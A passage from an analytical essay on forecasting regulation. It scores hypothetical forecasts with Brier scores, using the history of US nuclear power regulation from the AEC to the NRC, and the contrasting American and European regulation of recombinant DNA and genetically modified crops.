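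In 1972 the AEC forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. In May 1994 the country had 99 GW, as Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The AEC's successor agency began lowering the forecasts in 1975, and Cope and Bauman (1977) list the revisions in *Expansion Potential for Existing Nuclear Power Station Sites*.

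| Forecast (GW) | By 1980 | By 1985 | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | | |
| 1972 | | | 825 to 1,500 |
| 1974, low case | | 230 | 850 |
| 1975, low case | | 160 | 625 |
| Latest by 1977, low case | | 127 | 380 |
| Capacity reached | about 52 | about 79 | about 98 |

By a rough calculation, around half of the error in the AEC's 1972 forecast came from overestimating demand for electricity, which an analyst of reactor politics would have missed as well. The country had about 400 GW of total generating capacity in 1972, and demand had been doubling about every ten years. If that had continued, total capacity would have reached about 2,800 GW by 2000, and the AEC's range would have given nuclear plants between 29% and 54% of it. That share was a reasonable extrapolation, since nuclear plants had made up 36% to 49% of the capacity that utilities ordered from 1966 to 1968. But total capacity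 in 2000 was only about 810 GW, less than the AEC's lowest figure for nuclear plants alone. The total fell short of the extrapolation by a factor of about 3.5, and nuclear power's share of it, about 12%, fell short by a further factor of between 2.4 and 4.4.

The AEC was forecasting capacity and took regulation as given, so its figures can't be scored as predictions about rules, but they did depend on the pace of licensing. Growing from about 15 GW in 1972 to 825 GW in 2000 meant adding 29 GW, or about 29 large reactors, every year for 28 years. A forecaster could have spotted the licensing bottleneck without any theory of politics, because the AEC's regulatory staff were already falling behind. Between 1965 and 1970 their numbers grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, and the average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

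### What an analyst of actors could see in 1972

The AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and its commissioners worried openly about regulating too much. In 1955 one of them, Willard Libby, feared that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". A single congressional body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the AEC. It had eighteen members, nine from each chamber, and handled every bill on the subject. Congress usually adopted its recommendations. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) quotes two observers who said that in the early years the committee "was Congress" on atomic matters. The committee wanted reactors built quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* adds that the committee became so powerful through personalities and circumstances, not by Congress's design, which is a reason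 to doubt that its power would last.

The strongest evidence against a status quo forecast, in which this arrangement would continue, came from the courts. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read it narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, to consider environmental questions in a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them, and to put off these reviews until March 1971. Environmentalists sued over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the act "makes a mockery" of it. The AEC now had to do its own environmental review at every decision point, and Buck notes that this affected virtually every nuclear plant in operation or under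 review.

The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. That October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". An analyst who took the speech seriously would have concluded that the agency was starting to give up its promotional role.

The other major dispute was about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, a backup system must flood the core before it melts. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers tested the idea on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the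 result was not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep it quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and rushed out interim safety criteria in June 1971. When the news spread, scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. Public hearings on the criteria began in January 1972 and were still going on that December. They eventually took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

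In 1969 Minnesota ordered a plant to limit its radioactive releases to about 3% of what the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed. A March 1971 newspaper report, *U.S. Agency Under Fire*, listed the AEC's first chairman, David Lilienthal, among those questioning its reactor programme. By then utilities had begun adding cooling towers to new plants because lawsuits and delays over warm water discharged into rivers cost them more than the towers.

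From this evidence, an analyst could have forecast that licensing would become slower and more demanding, and that the AEC might not keep both of its jobs. A 50% forecast that it would lose one of them by the end of 1977 would have had a Brier score of 0.25, and a status quo forecast of 5% would have scored 0.90. It is easy to choose 50% in hindsight, but some of the evidence in 1972 pointed the other way. Schlesinger called the long-term outlook for nuclear power "bullish", utilities were ordering more reactors after Calvert Cliffs than before it, and the AEC had shown that it could adapt. An analysis of the AEC, the courts and the committee also would not have produced a figure for nuclear capacity in 2000.

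### Image and venue

In the best-known explanation of the AEC's decline, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call an arrangement like the AEC and its committee a policy monopoly. According to *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2010), a monopoly needs an institution that limits who takes part in decisions and a simple, attractive idea that makes outsiders content to stay away. For nuclear power, the idea was economic progress managed by experts. While people accepted it, small changes met resistance and died out.

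Opponents break a policy monopoly by changing the issue's public image. Once they had associated reactors with danger and environmental damage, judges, state officials and other members of Congress had reasons to get involved, which gave people who had lost in the old venue new places to press their case. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe what follows as positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. The newcomers then write new rules and set up new institutions, which remain after the public loses interest. This account adds to path dependence an explanation of how one path ends and another begins.

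To test the idea, Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book, set out to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They coded magazine articles, *New York Times* coverage, congressional hearings, lists of associations, stock indices and regulatory records, and compared trends over time. By their account, Americans in 1955 believed that atoms would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous. Walker and Wellock's work in the AEC's archives supports this timing. They conclude that by the summer of 1971 public distrust of the agency was growing and support for nuclear power was falling, years before any serious accident at a large commercial plant.

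The theory would have helped a forecaster in 1972 less than this suggests. Baumgartner and Jones built it partly from the nuclear case, so the case can't independently test it. Part of the theory was available at the time, since E. E. Schattschneider had argued in 1960 that the losing side in a political conflict tries to draw in more people. But neither his argument nor the later theory specifies how long a monopoly will last or which challenge will succeed. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that getting an issue onto the national agenda does not guarantee major change, because opponents of reform often blunt it at the decision stage. Hegelich, Fraune and Knollmann (2015), in *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, later used data mining to try to draw specific predictions from the theory, with US nuclear policy as their trial case. For a forecaster without their data,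 the theory is most useful as a list of signs to watch. One is the number of separate venues that claim a say over an industry, which is easy to count and was rising by 1972.

### The AEC's break-up

The AEC lost its double role as promoter and regulator of nuclear power within two years of the test date. Critics had long complained that the two roles conflicted, while the industry complained that licences took too long. After the oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. The AEC itself had asked for the separation in 1973. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

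On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC into two agencies. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the split, dates the start of the new agencies to 19 January 1975. About 1,970 AEC staff went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and 6,320 went to an energy research agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Congress also abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, and several ordinary committees took over its work.

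A president who wanted more reactors asked for the break-up during an energy crisis that nobody had predicted, and the critics supported it for their own reasons. An analyst forecasting the break-up in 1972 would probably have expected critics to force it on an unwilling government. As in the Colorado example, a forecast has to count more than one route to the same outcome.

### Did Three Mile Island stop the industry?

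On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost cooling water. The emergency cooling worked, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. People also feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 left the area over five days. Very little radiation escaped. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 got out.

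Reactor orders in the United States collapsed years before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which many people believe stopped the American nuclear industry. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any year before, but fewer than five a year from 1975 to 1978. The last order of that era came in 1978, and no reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 entered service. Utilities had also cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the accident. The accident therefore fails a hoop test as an explanation of why orders stopped, because utilities would have had to keep ordering reactors until March 1979 and stop afterwards.

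The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may still have persuaded some owners to abandon unfinished reactors. Reactors took about a decade to build, so those ordered in 1974 were incomplete when it happened. Most owners of plants closer to completion kept building. The accident may also have prevented orders from recovering in the 1980s. The NRC stopped granting operating licences after the accident, issued the first new full-power licence in August 1980, and then licensed more than 40 other reactors in nine years. The number of operable reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991.

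Slower growth in electricity demand fits the timing of the collapse much better. Growth fell sharply after the embargo, and Gielecki and Hewlett point out that this reduced the need for large new plants of any kind. Utilities cancelled coal plants too, which is consistent with that explanation. But slower demand growth can't explain why they kept ordering some coal plants and stopped ordering nuclear ones altogether. Cost explains that better. A nuclear plant is cheap to fuel but very expensive to build, so its cost depends heavily on construction time and interest rates.

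Utilities faced high interest rates in 1974 and much higher ones from late 1979, while reviews, redesigns and lawsuits were making construction longer. Each problem made the other more expensive. If a utility spends the same amount each year on a plant and pays interest on its borrowing until the plant opens, six years of construction at 6% interest adds about 20% to the cost. Doubling either the construction time or the interest rate raises the added cost to about 46%, and doubling both raises it to about 124%.

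Litigation is the least likely sole cause. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came in July 1971, and utilities placed a record number of orders two years later. Litigation probably acted through delays, which did little harm while borrowing was cheap and demand was growing, but a great deal afterwards. Most likely, therefore, falling demand and the cost of finance ended the orders in 1974 and 1975, slower licensing and construction made many existing orders unprofitable, and the accident made a recovery less likely. Nobody can give each cause an exact share, because the cost of a delay depended on the interest rate.

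The accident did change the rules for reactors that were already running. The NRC set stricter requirements for training, testing and licensing operators and stationed at least two resident inspectors at every site. It had concentrated on large broken pipes, and now it also began to study how small equipment failures could grow into large ones. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before 1979, but nobody had put the reports together, so the NRC created an office to do it. Reactors were out of service more than 30% of the time in every year from 1979 to 1989, partly because owners had to shut them down to meet the new requirements.

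The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, calls such a sudden and visible harm a focusing event. He argues that an event changes policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use it, and that groups that benefit from the existing rules try to contain it. This fits Three Mile Island, because critics had been arguing about emergency cooling for eight years. But an earlier accident suggests that organised critics are not enough. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while looking for air leaks with a lighted candle. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Many of the same critics were active then, yet the fire led mainly to more attention to fire prevention. Three Mile Island probably had a larger effect on policy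 because it involved days of public uncertainty and a large evacuation.

The accident also opened new venues for contesting nuclear plants. Because of the confusion over the evacuation, the NRC demanded better emergency plans, which required the cooperation of state and local governments. Emergency planning became the central issue in two of the longest licensing fights, over Seabrook in New Hampshire and Shoreham on Long Island. County and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan for Shoreham. Its owner finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

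### France

France is a useful comparison because its planners also greatly overestimated electricity demand. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan for about 80 reactors by 1985 and 170 by 2000. France never came close to 170, but it built 56 reactors in about fifteen years, and nuclear power has supplied most of its electricity since the 1980s. It sold its surplus electricity to its neighbours.

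The actors with the power to stop a plant were different in France. Électricité de France, a state-owned company with a near-monopoly, ordered reactors to a few standard designs and borrowed with state backing, so slower demand did not threaten it with bankruptcy. Parliament did not vote on the programme, and opponents won no court case comparable to Calvert Cliffs. Tens of thousands protested at Creys-Malville in 1977, and in 1981 a new president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant planned for Plogoff in Brittany. A forecaster who extended the demand trend would have been wrong in both countries, but one who asked who could cancel a plant, and who would pay if it wasn't needed, would have expected France to build a larger share of its plan. France built about a third of what it had envisaged for 2000, while the United States reached about an eighth of the AEC's lowest figure. The comparison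 can't show how much of this gap came from the number of venues where a plant could be stopped, because ownership and finance also differed.

### The regulator since 2024

The regulatory arrangement that the United States adopted in 1974 has come under new pressure. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and sets a goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level. A month later he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the reforms are making regulation more efficient, but warns that further changes could undermine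 public confidence unless they are carefully targeted.

The NRC's procedures were never permanently locked in. Longstreth and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the agency, including what they call a "near-death experience" in the 1990s. Utilities had also begun ordering reactors again well before 2024, and two that a Georgia company ordered in 2008 entered service in 2023 and 2024. The separation between promoting nuclear power and regulating it has lasted much longer. Congress has kept the two apart for over fifty years, and the 2024 act did not merge the NRC with the Department of Energy. The clearest sign of a return to the older path is a separate order that Trump signed in May 2025, which lets the Department of Energy approve some test reactors without an NRC licence. For those reactors, one agency again both promotes the technology and judges its safety, as the AEC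 did.

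## Genetic engineering in the United States and Europe

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another. By the late 1990s American farmers were planting crops made this way under laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The European Union had written special laws for genetically modified crops but had stopped approving any. Well-informed people on both sides of the Atlantic had expected something else. In early 1977 most observers in Washington thought Congress would soon pass a statute on genetic engineering, but it never did. In early 1996 European regulators were approving modified crops and looking for ways to do it faster, but within three years they had stopped.

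### From a pause to federal guidelines

In the recombinant DNA technique, researchers use enzymes to cut DNA at particular points, join pieces from different species, and usually let a bacterium copy the result. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

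Splicing became much easier after other researchers found a better enzyme, and in 1973 participants at a scientific conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July they asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

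About 150 molecular biologists, some 90 of them American, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991), who became director of NIH a few months later, recounts the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The scientists disagreed about how dangerous each type of experiment was and lacked the data to settle the question. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this talk did much to unite the scientists. The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and the next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people voted against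 the statement as a whole, including James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and had joined in the 1974 call for a pause.

The day after the meeting ended, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. From then on, the United States had a regulator for most of this research, although Congress had not voted to create one.

NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited the most dangerous experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions (P1) to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers (P4). For some riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the objections raised at a public hearing on the draft. Some people thought too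 little was known about the risks, some wanted more members of the public involved, and some pointed out that the rules did not bind companies that took no federal money. NIH broadly followed the scientific experts' recommendations.

The loudest opposition came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. On the evening that federal officials announced the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on whether to allow the work in his city. The council asked for a moratorium on P3 research and appointed a review board of citizens. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, the board met publicly twice a week throughout the autumn and heard from researchers and their critics. In February 1977 the council allowed the research under an ordinance that added a city biohazards committee and site inspections to the NIH rules. Citizens' groups in Ann Arbor,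 Princeton, San Diego and other cities were holding similar debates.

### Washington in April 1977

The test is to forecast, as of 15 April 1977, whether Congress will enact a statute regulating recombinant DNA research before it finishes its work at the end of 1978.

Most of the evidence suggested that Congress would pass a law. In March a committee of federal agencies, which President Ford had set up the year before, recommended legislation that would cover private companies as well as universities. The Carter administration drafted a bill, and it was introduced by Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers, who chaired the health subcommittees that would handle it. Rogers had already held a hearing on 17 March, and the title of its transcript, House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), lists three House bills. Members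 of Congress would introduce sixteen bills in all over a few years. Even many researchers wanted a federal law that spring. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported later that year that they hoped it would set uniform rules for universities and industry. Participants at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March debated what a law should contain and took for granted that there would be one. Time's *Doomsday*, a long article from that April, referred to "the impending federal legislation".

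The evidence on the other side was less conspicuous. NIH already supervised most of the work, so a statute would mainly extend supervision to private companies. Watson had been campaigning against any law since 1975, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. At a Senate hearing in early April, Norton Zinder, a geneticist who had signed the 1974 call for a pause, pleaded with Congress to act with extreme care and without haste. Cambridge had just adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, so every bill had to address whether cities could still do that under a national law. The administration's draft did not stop cities from setting stricter rules, but Harvard wanted the federal government to override them.

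In April 1977, alarm, hearings, local ordinances and bills were all increasing. Someone following that trend might have given a law a 90% chance, which is roughly what contemporaries seem to have believed. Someone who instead considered each actor's decision might have put the chance that both committees would report a bill at 80%, that both chambers would then pass one at 60%, that they would agree on a single text at 60%, and that Carter would sign it at 95%. Multiplying these gives a 27% chance of a law.

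The status quo forecast is the chance that at least one bill on the subject will pass. About 4% of bills have become law in recent Congresses. If sixteen bills each had an independent 4% chance, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or 48%. The bills were rivals and their chances mostly rose and fell together, so the true figure must lie between 4% and 48%.

| Forecast on 15 April 1977 | Chance of a statute | Brier score (no statute passed) |
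|---|---|---|
| Trend and contemporary opinion | 90% | 0.81 |
| Sixteen independent bills | 48% | 0.23 |
| Actors and mechanisms | 27% | 0.07 |
| Past rate for a single bill | 4% | 0.002 |

The actor forecast does well here, partly because of hindsight. An analyst who expected the chambers to settle the dispute over local rules, as they settle most such disputes, could have put both middle steps at 90%, which would have raised the forecast to 62% and the score to 0.38. The method drew attention to this dispute, but the forecaster still had to guess how much it mattered.

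### Why none of the bills passed

Historians and participants give several reasons, and their order in time helps to weigh them.

Scientists who had favoured a federal law because it would protect them from city councils turned against the legislation during 1977. The Senate bill had grown much tougher than the one they had asked for, and might be worse for them than the councils. Fields reported that it would create a national commission of eleven members, six of whom could not be biologists. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* described a system of licences and inspectors, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. By July, Science News' *Biologists Oppose DNA Research Bills* (1977) was reporting the scientists' opposition.

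Estimates of the risk also fell. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether *E. coli* K-12, the strain that laboratories used, could turn into a strain that caused epidemics. Fredrickson writes that after this meeting scientists no longer regarded this as a serious hazard. Opponents of the bills could now argue that Congress was about to create a bureaucracy to guard against a danger that nobody had detected.

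The new estimates alone probably did not kill the legislation, because the bills did not fade soon after Falmouth. In June 1978, Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that a House bill had passed out of committee and was expected on the floor shortly. Zimmerman, a House staff member, describes this modest bill in *The Recombinant DNA Act* as a two-year interim measure to extend the safety requirements of the NIH guidelines to all research, public and private. Falling estimates of risk probably led legislators to demand less, so they had less to lose if the bill failed.

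The dispute over local rules fits the timing better. Harvard lobbied hard for a clause that would let federal standards override local ones. With two other universities, it formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the clause in the House, Harvard withdrew its support, and Rogers produced a version that restored the clause. Kennedy supported the right of cities and states to be stricter. Chira's sources in the Senate thought that Kennedy's bill could not pass there without some form of override, and there were rumours that he was losing interest and might withdraw it. The White House had moved from supporting no override to supporting a moderate one. An official there explained that Cambridge seemed to have worked out a livable compromise and that "we'd hate to override the work of the community".

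Disputes like this often end in a compromise when both sides badly want a law, but here neither side needed one because NIH was already in charge. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson was convinced that the NIH committee was enough to regulate the research, and he opened its deliberations to the public to answer charges of secrecy. NIH could also change its rules without asking Congress. In 1978 it proposed to lower the containment levels for some work and to let local committees approve experiments provisionally. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth called this an attempt to soften the standards before any law took effect. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were a year old and predated the legislation. Whatever the motive, researchers could expect lighter rules if Congress did nothing,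 and NIH issued the revised guidelines at the end of the year.

In May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked the secretary of health, education and welfare to extend the guidelines to industry under an existing public health law. The department's lawyers advised that doing so might exceed his authority, and the department said it preferred new legislation. Congress adjourned that autumn without passing any.

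Most likely, therefore, the override dispute caused the delay, the agency's presence made it tolerable, and the scientists' lobbying and the new risk estimates reduced the number of people who minded. An analyst in April 1977 could have seen the agency and the override problem, but the Falmouth meeting was still two months away, and the scientists' change of mind depended on a Senate text that did not yet exist.

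### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

After 1978 the arrangement at NIH became harder to replace. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes, and NIH continued to exempt experiments and hand decisions to local committees. Companies that took no federal money began to follow the guidelines voluntarily. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a modified bacterium, which drew investors into the industry and gave them a stake in predictable rules.

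The next challenge came when researchers wanted to test modified organisms outdoors. NIH approved a field test of bacteria that University of California scientists had altered to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which opponents had used against the Atomic Energy Commission in the Calvert Cliffs case. In May 1984 a federal judge halted the experiment because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. NIH had a guideline for laboratories but no clear mandate over farmland, so several agencies and congressional committees took an interest.

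In June 1986 the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws instead of a new statute. It divided responsibility for modified organisms among agencies by type of product. The Department of Agriculture would review plants that might be pests, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) food and drugs. The principle was that gene splicing was not dangerous in itself, so a modified tomato should be examined like any other tomato. In 1992 the FDA concluded that most foods from modified plants needed no special approval or label.

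The agencies did not always cooperate. By 1990, Fredrickson notes, the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend their coordinating committee until it was reformed. But Congress has never replaced the framework with a general statute on genetic engineering. A status quo forecast that no such law would pass, made in 1977 and renewed every two years, would have been right each time for almost half a century.

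Congress also left the framework unchanged after a scandal in 2000. That September, campaigners found traces of StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and regulators tightened their practice.

### Europe on 1 March 1996

European governments had followed Asilomar closely, and several adopted guidelines like those of NIH. Their approach diverged from the American one in the second half of the 1980s. Denmark passed a law on gene technology in 1986, Germany was preparing one, and the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, worried that different national rules would break up the common market. In April 1990 the member states adopted Directive 90/220, on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. It regulated organisms based on how they were made, whereas American regulators looked at the product.

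Under the directive, a company applied to one member state, whose regulators assessed the product and sent the file to the others. If none objected, the company could sell it across the Community. If any did, national representatives voted, and if they could not agree, the decision went to ministers in the Council. If the ministers did not decide, the Commission could approve the product on its own. A separate clause let a government provisionally ban an approved product in its own territory if it had reason to think the product dangerous. The directive exempted plants that breeders had altered by mutagenesis, which then meant using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

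Suppose that on 1 March 1996 a forecaster considers whether the EU will, before 2000, begin a period of at least two years without approving any new modified crop. The recent record gave little reason to expect it. The Commission had introduced a simplified procedure for field trials of crops in 1994 and was considering how to lighten the directive. In February 1996 it approved a modified rapeseed. In the same month two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée from modified tomatoes, labelled as such, and it sold well. The rules had been in force for more than four years, and approvals were increasing.

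A careful reader of the directive could still have seen where a halt might come from, because each of the fifteen governments could object to an application or ban a product at home. Austria, which had joined in 1995, and Denmark were sceptical. EU surveys had found that optimism about biotechnology fell between 1991 and 1993, so even a trend forecaster might have been warned if they had followed opinion polls instead of approvals. But none of this suggested that a majority of governments would want to stop.

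Suppose the forecaster also considered a shock, and put the chance of a major food scandal by 1999 at 30%. The chance of a halt might have been 35% with a scandal and 5% without one. The total chance of a halt is then 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 14%. A status quo forecast might have been 5%. The halt did happen, so the two forecasts score 0.74 and 0.90 respectively, both of which are poor.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, "mad cow disease") had probably infected people. Ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe. A week later the EU banned exports of British beef. The forecaster who had written down the separate estimates could immediately revise the forecast to 35%, which would score 0.42, while the forecaster who had only extended the record had no stated reason to change.

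### How the approvals stopped

At first regulators carried on as before. On 3 April, two weeks after the British announcement, the Commission approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had altered to tolerate its weedkiller. The first shipments arrived that autumn. Modified beans were only about 2% of the American crop, but exporters had mixed them with the rest, so neither shops nor shoppers in Europe could avoid them in the many processed foods that contain soy. Greenpeace organised protests at ports, and retailers asked for separate supplies.

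Meanwhile the voting rules let the Commission approve an insect-resistant maize against nearly every government, which left it without allies. In June 1996 only France supported the application in the Council, but the ministers could not overturn the Commission's proposal without unanimity, and the Commission approved the maize a few months later. Austria and Luxembourg promptly used the safeguard clause to ban it, and the European Parliament condemned the approval almost unanimously. In April 1997 more than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in food.

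Retailers moved faster than legislators. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own brands. The larger British supermarkets and the British arms of food manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé followed in 1999, after a public dispute over a scientist's claim that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Shops stopped selling the tomato purée that year.

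The Commission issued its last approvals in October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, led by France, declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products, and seven others promised to be cautious. No law imposed a moratorium, but applications stalled because the Commission would not force them through again.

Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive with stricter risk assessment, monitoring after sale, and approvals limited to ten years. Two regulations of 2003 required labels on food and animal feed made from modified crops, even if no modified DNA remained in the product, and gave the scientific assessment to a new European food safety agency. In May 2004 the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import, ending a halt on approvals that had lasted more than five and a half years. The governments that had asked for stricter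 rules mostly kept voting against approvals after the rules were adopted.

### Why Europe and the United States diverged

The political scientist David Vogel attributes much of the difference between the United States and Europe to food scandals and other regulatory failures. He argues that American health and environmental rules were often stricter than European ones until the mid-1980s, and that Europeans then lost trust in their authorities after a series of failures, the worst of which was BSE. George Gaskell and colleagues compared surveys from the late 1990s and likewise found that Americans trusted their food regulators much more than Europeans trusted theirs.

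BSE alone is not a sufficient explanation. Austria had no case in its own cattle until 2001, yet it banned the maize in early 1997. Britain had by far the most cases, but its government remained one of the more favourable to modified crops. The United States had its own scandal, StarLink, without a comparable result, though nobody was shown to have died from it. The timing still partly supports Vogel. British shoppers bought the labelled purée before March 1996 and for some time after, and the BSE scandal gave campaigners a story people already believed, in which officials and scientists had wrongly said that food was safe.

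Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, who studied the transatlantic dispute over these crops, give more weight to institutions and their timing. By 1986 the United States had chosen to regulate them through existing laws and expert agencies. Europe had a special law that made every application a separate political decision, which many governments could obstruct. BSE then arrived before modified crops were well established in Europe. Thomas Bernauer adds that governments with strict rules could push the rest of the EU towards stricter rules, because the alternative was a broken single market. This account fits the maize affair well, but it predicts friction better than a complete halt, since the same directive had produced approvals for several years.

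The sociologist Rachel Schurman instead points to the few large supermarket chains that sold much of Europe's food. They competed on reputation and had their own brands, so campaigners could push one chain to change and rely on the others to follow. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman point to European chemical companies, which were strong in pesticides. The new American seeds threatened to replace those pesticides, so the companies had less reason to fight for the technology. This explanation is less convincing for 1996, when several European companies were awaiting approval for their own modified crops.

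Sheila Jasanoff, who compared biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany, attributes the difference to political culture, the settled ways in which a public expects experts to justify their decisions. Americans framed the issue as the safety of particular products, while Germans, for example, debated a whole programme of technological change. This helps explain why the same evidence persuaded one public and left another unmoved. But culture changes slowly, so it doesn't easily explain why Europe's policy reversed within three years. Americans had also voiced similar fears. In 1976 the mayor of an American university city warned of a Frankenstein crawling out of the laboratory, much as European campaigners talked of "Frankenstein foods" two decades later.

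| Explanation | What a forecaster could have known on 1 March 1996 | What it would have supported |
|---|---|---|
| Food scandals | BSE in cattle, but no announced link to human deaths | A higher chance of a halt if a scandal came |
| Institutions | The full text of the directive and the list of sceptical governments | Frequent objections and national bans |
| Industry structure | Supermarkets' market shares and own brands | Quick withdrawal by shops once one chain moved |
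| Political culture | Earlier debates in each country | Lasting differences, with no date attached |

A forecaster could have used both institutions and industry structure, because the facts behind them were public and changed slowly. Those facts would have predicted how opposition would spread if it started. Only the scandal explains why it started when it did, and a forecaster could have included a scandal only as a possibility. Political culture would have been the least useful, since it is compatible with approvals before 1996 and with none after 1998. All four explanations also come from people who knew the outcome. They probably agree on the main events for that reason, and disagree about how much each cause mattered because one comparison between two continents cannot separate causes that occurred together.

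### Was Europe locked in?

After 2004 the European rules showed signs of path dependence. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) estimate in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the studies needed for approval often cost several tens of millions of euros, so in effect only large multinationals can afford them. Small breeders and public laboratories, which might have argued for lighter rules, had no products to defend. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012. Supermarkets had organised their supply chains around unmodified ingredients. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the cultivation of approved crops without giving a safety reason, and most of them did so for all or part of their territory. Farmers in the EU now grow one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

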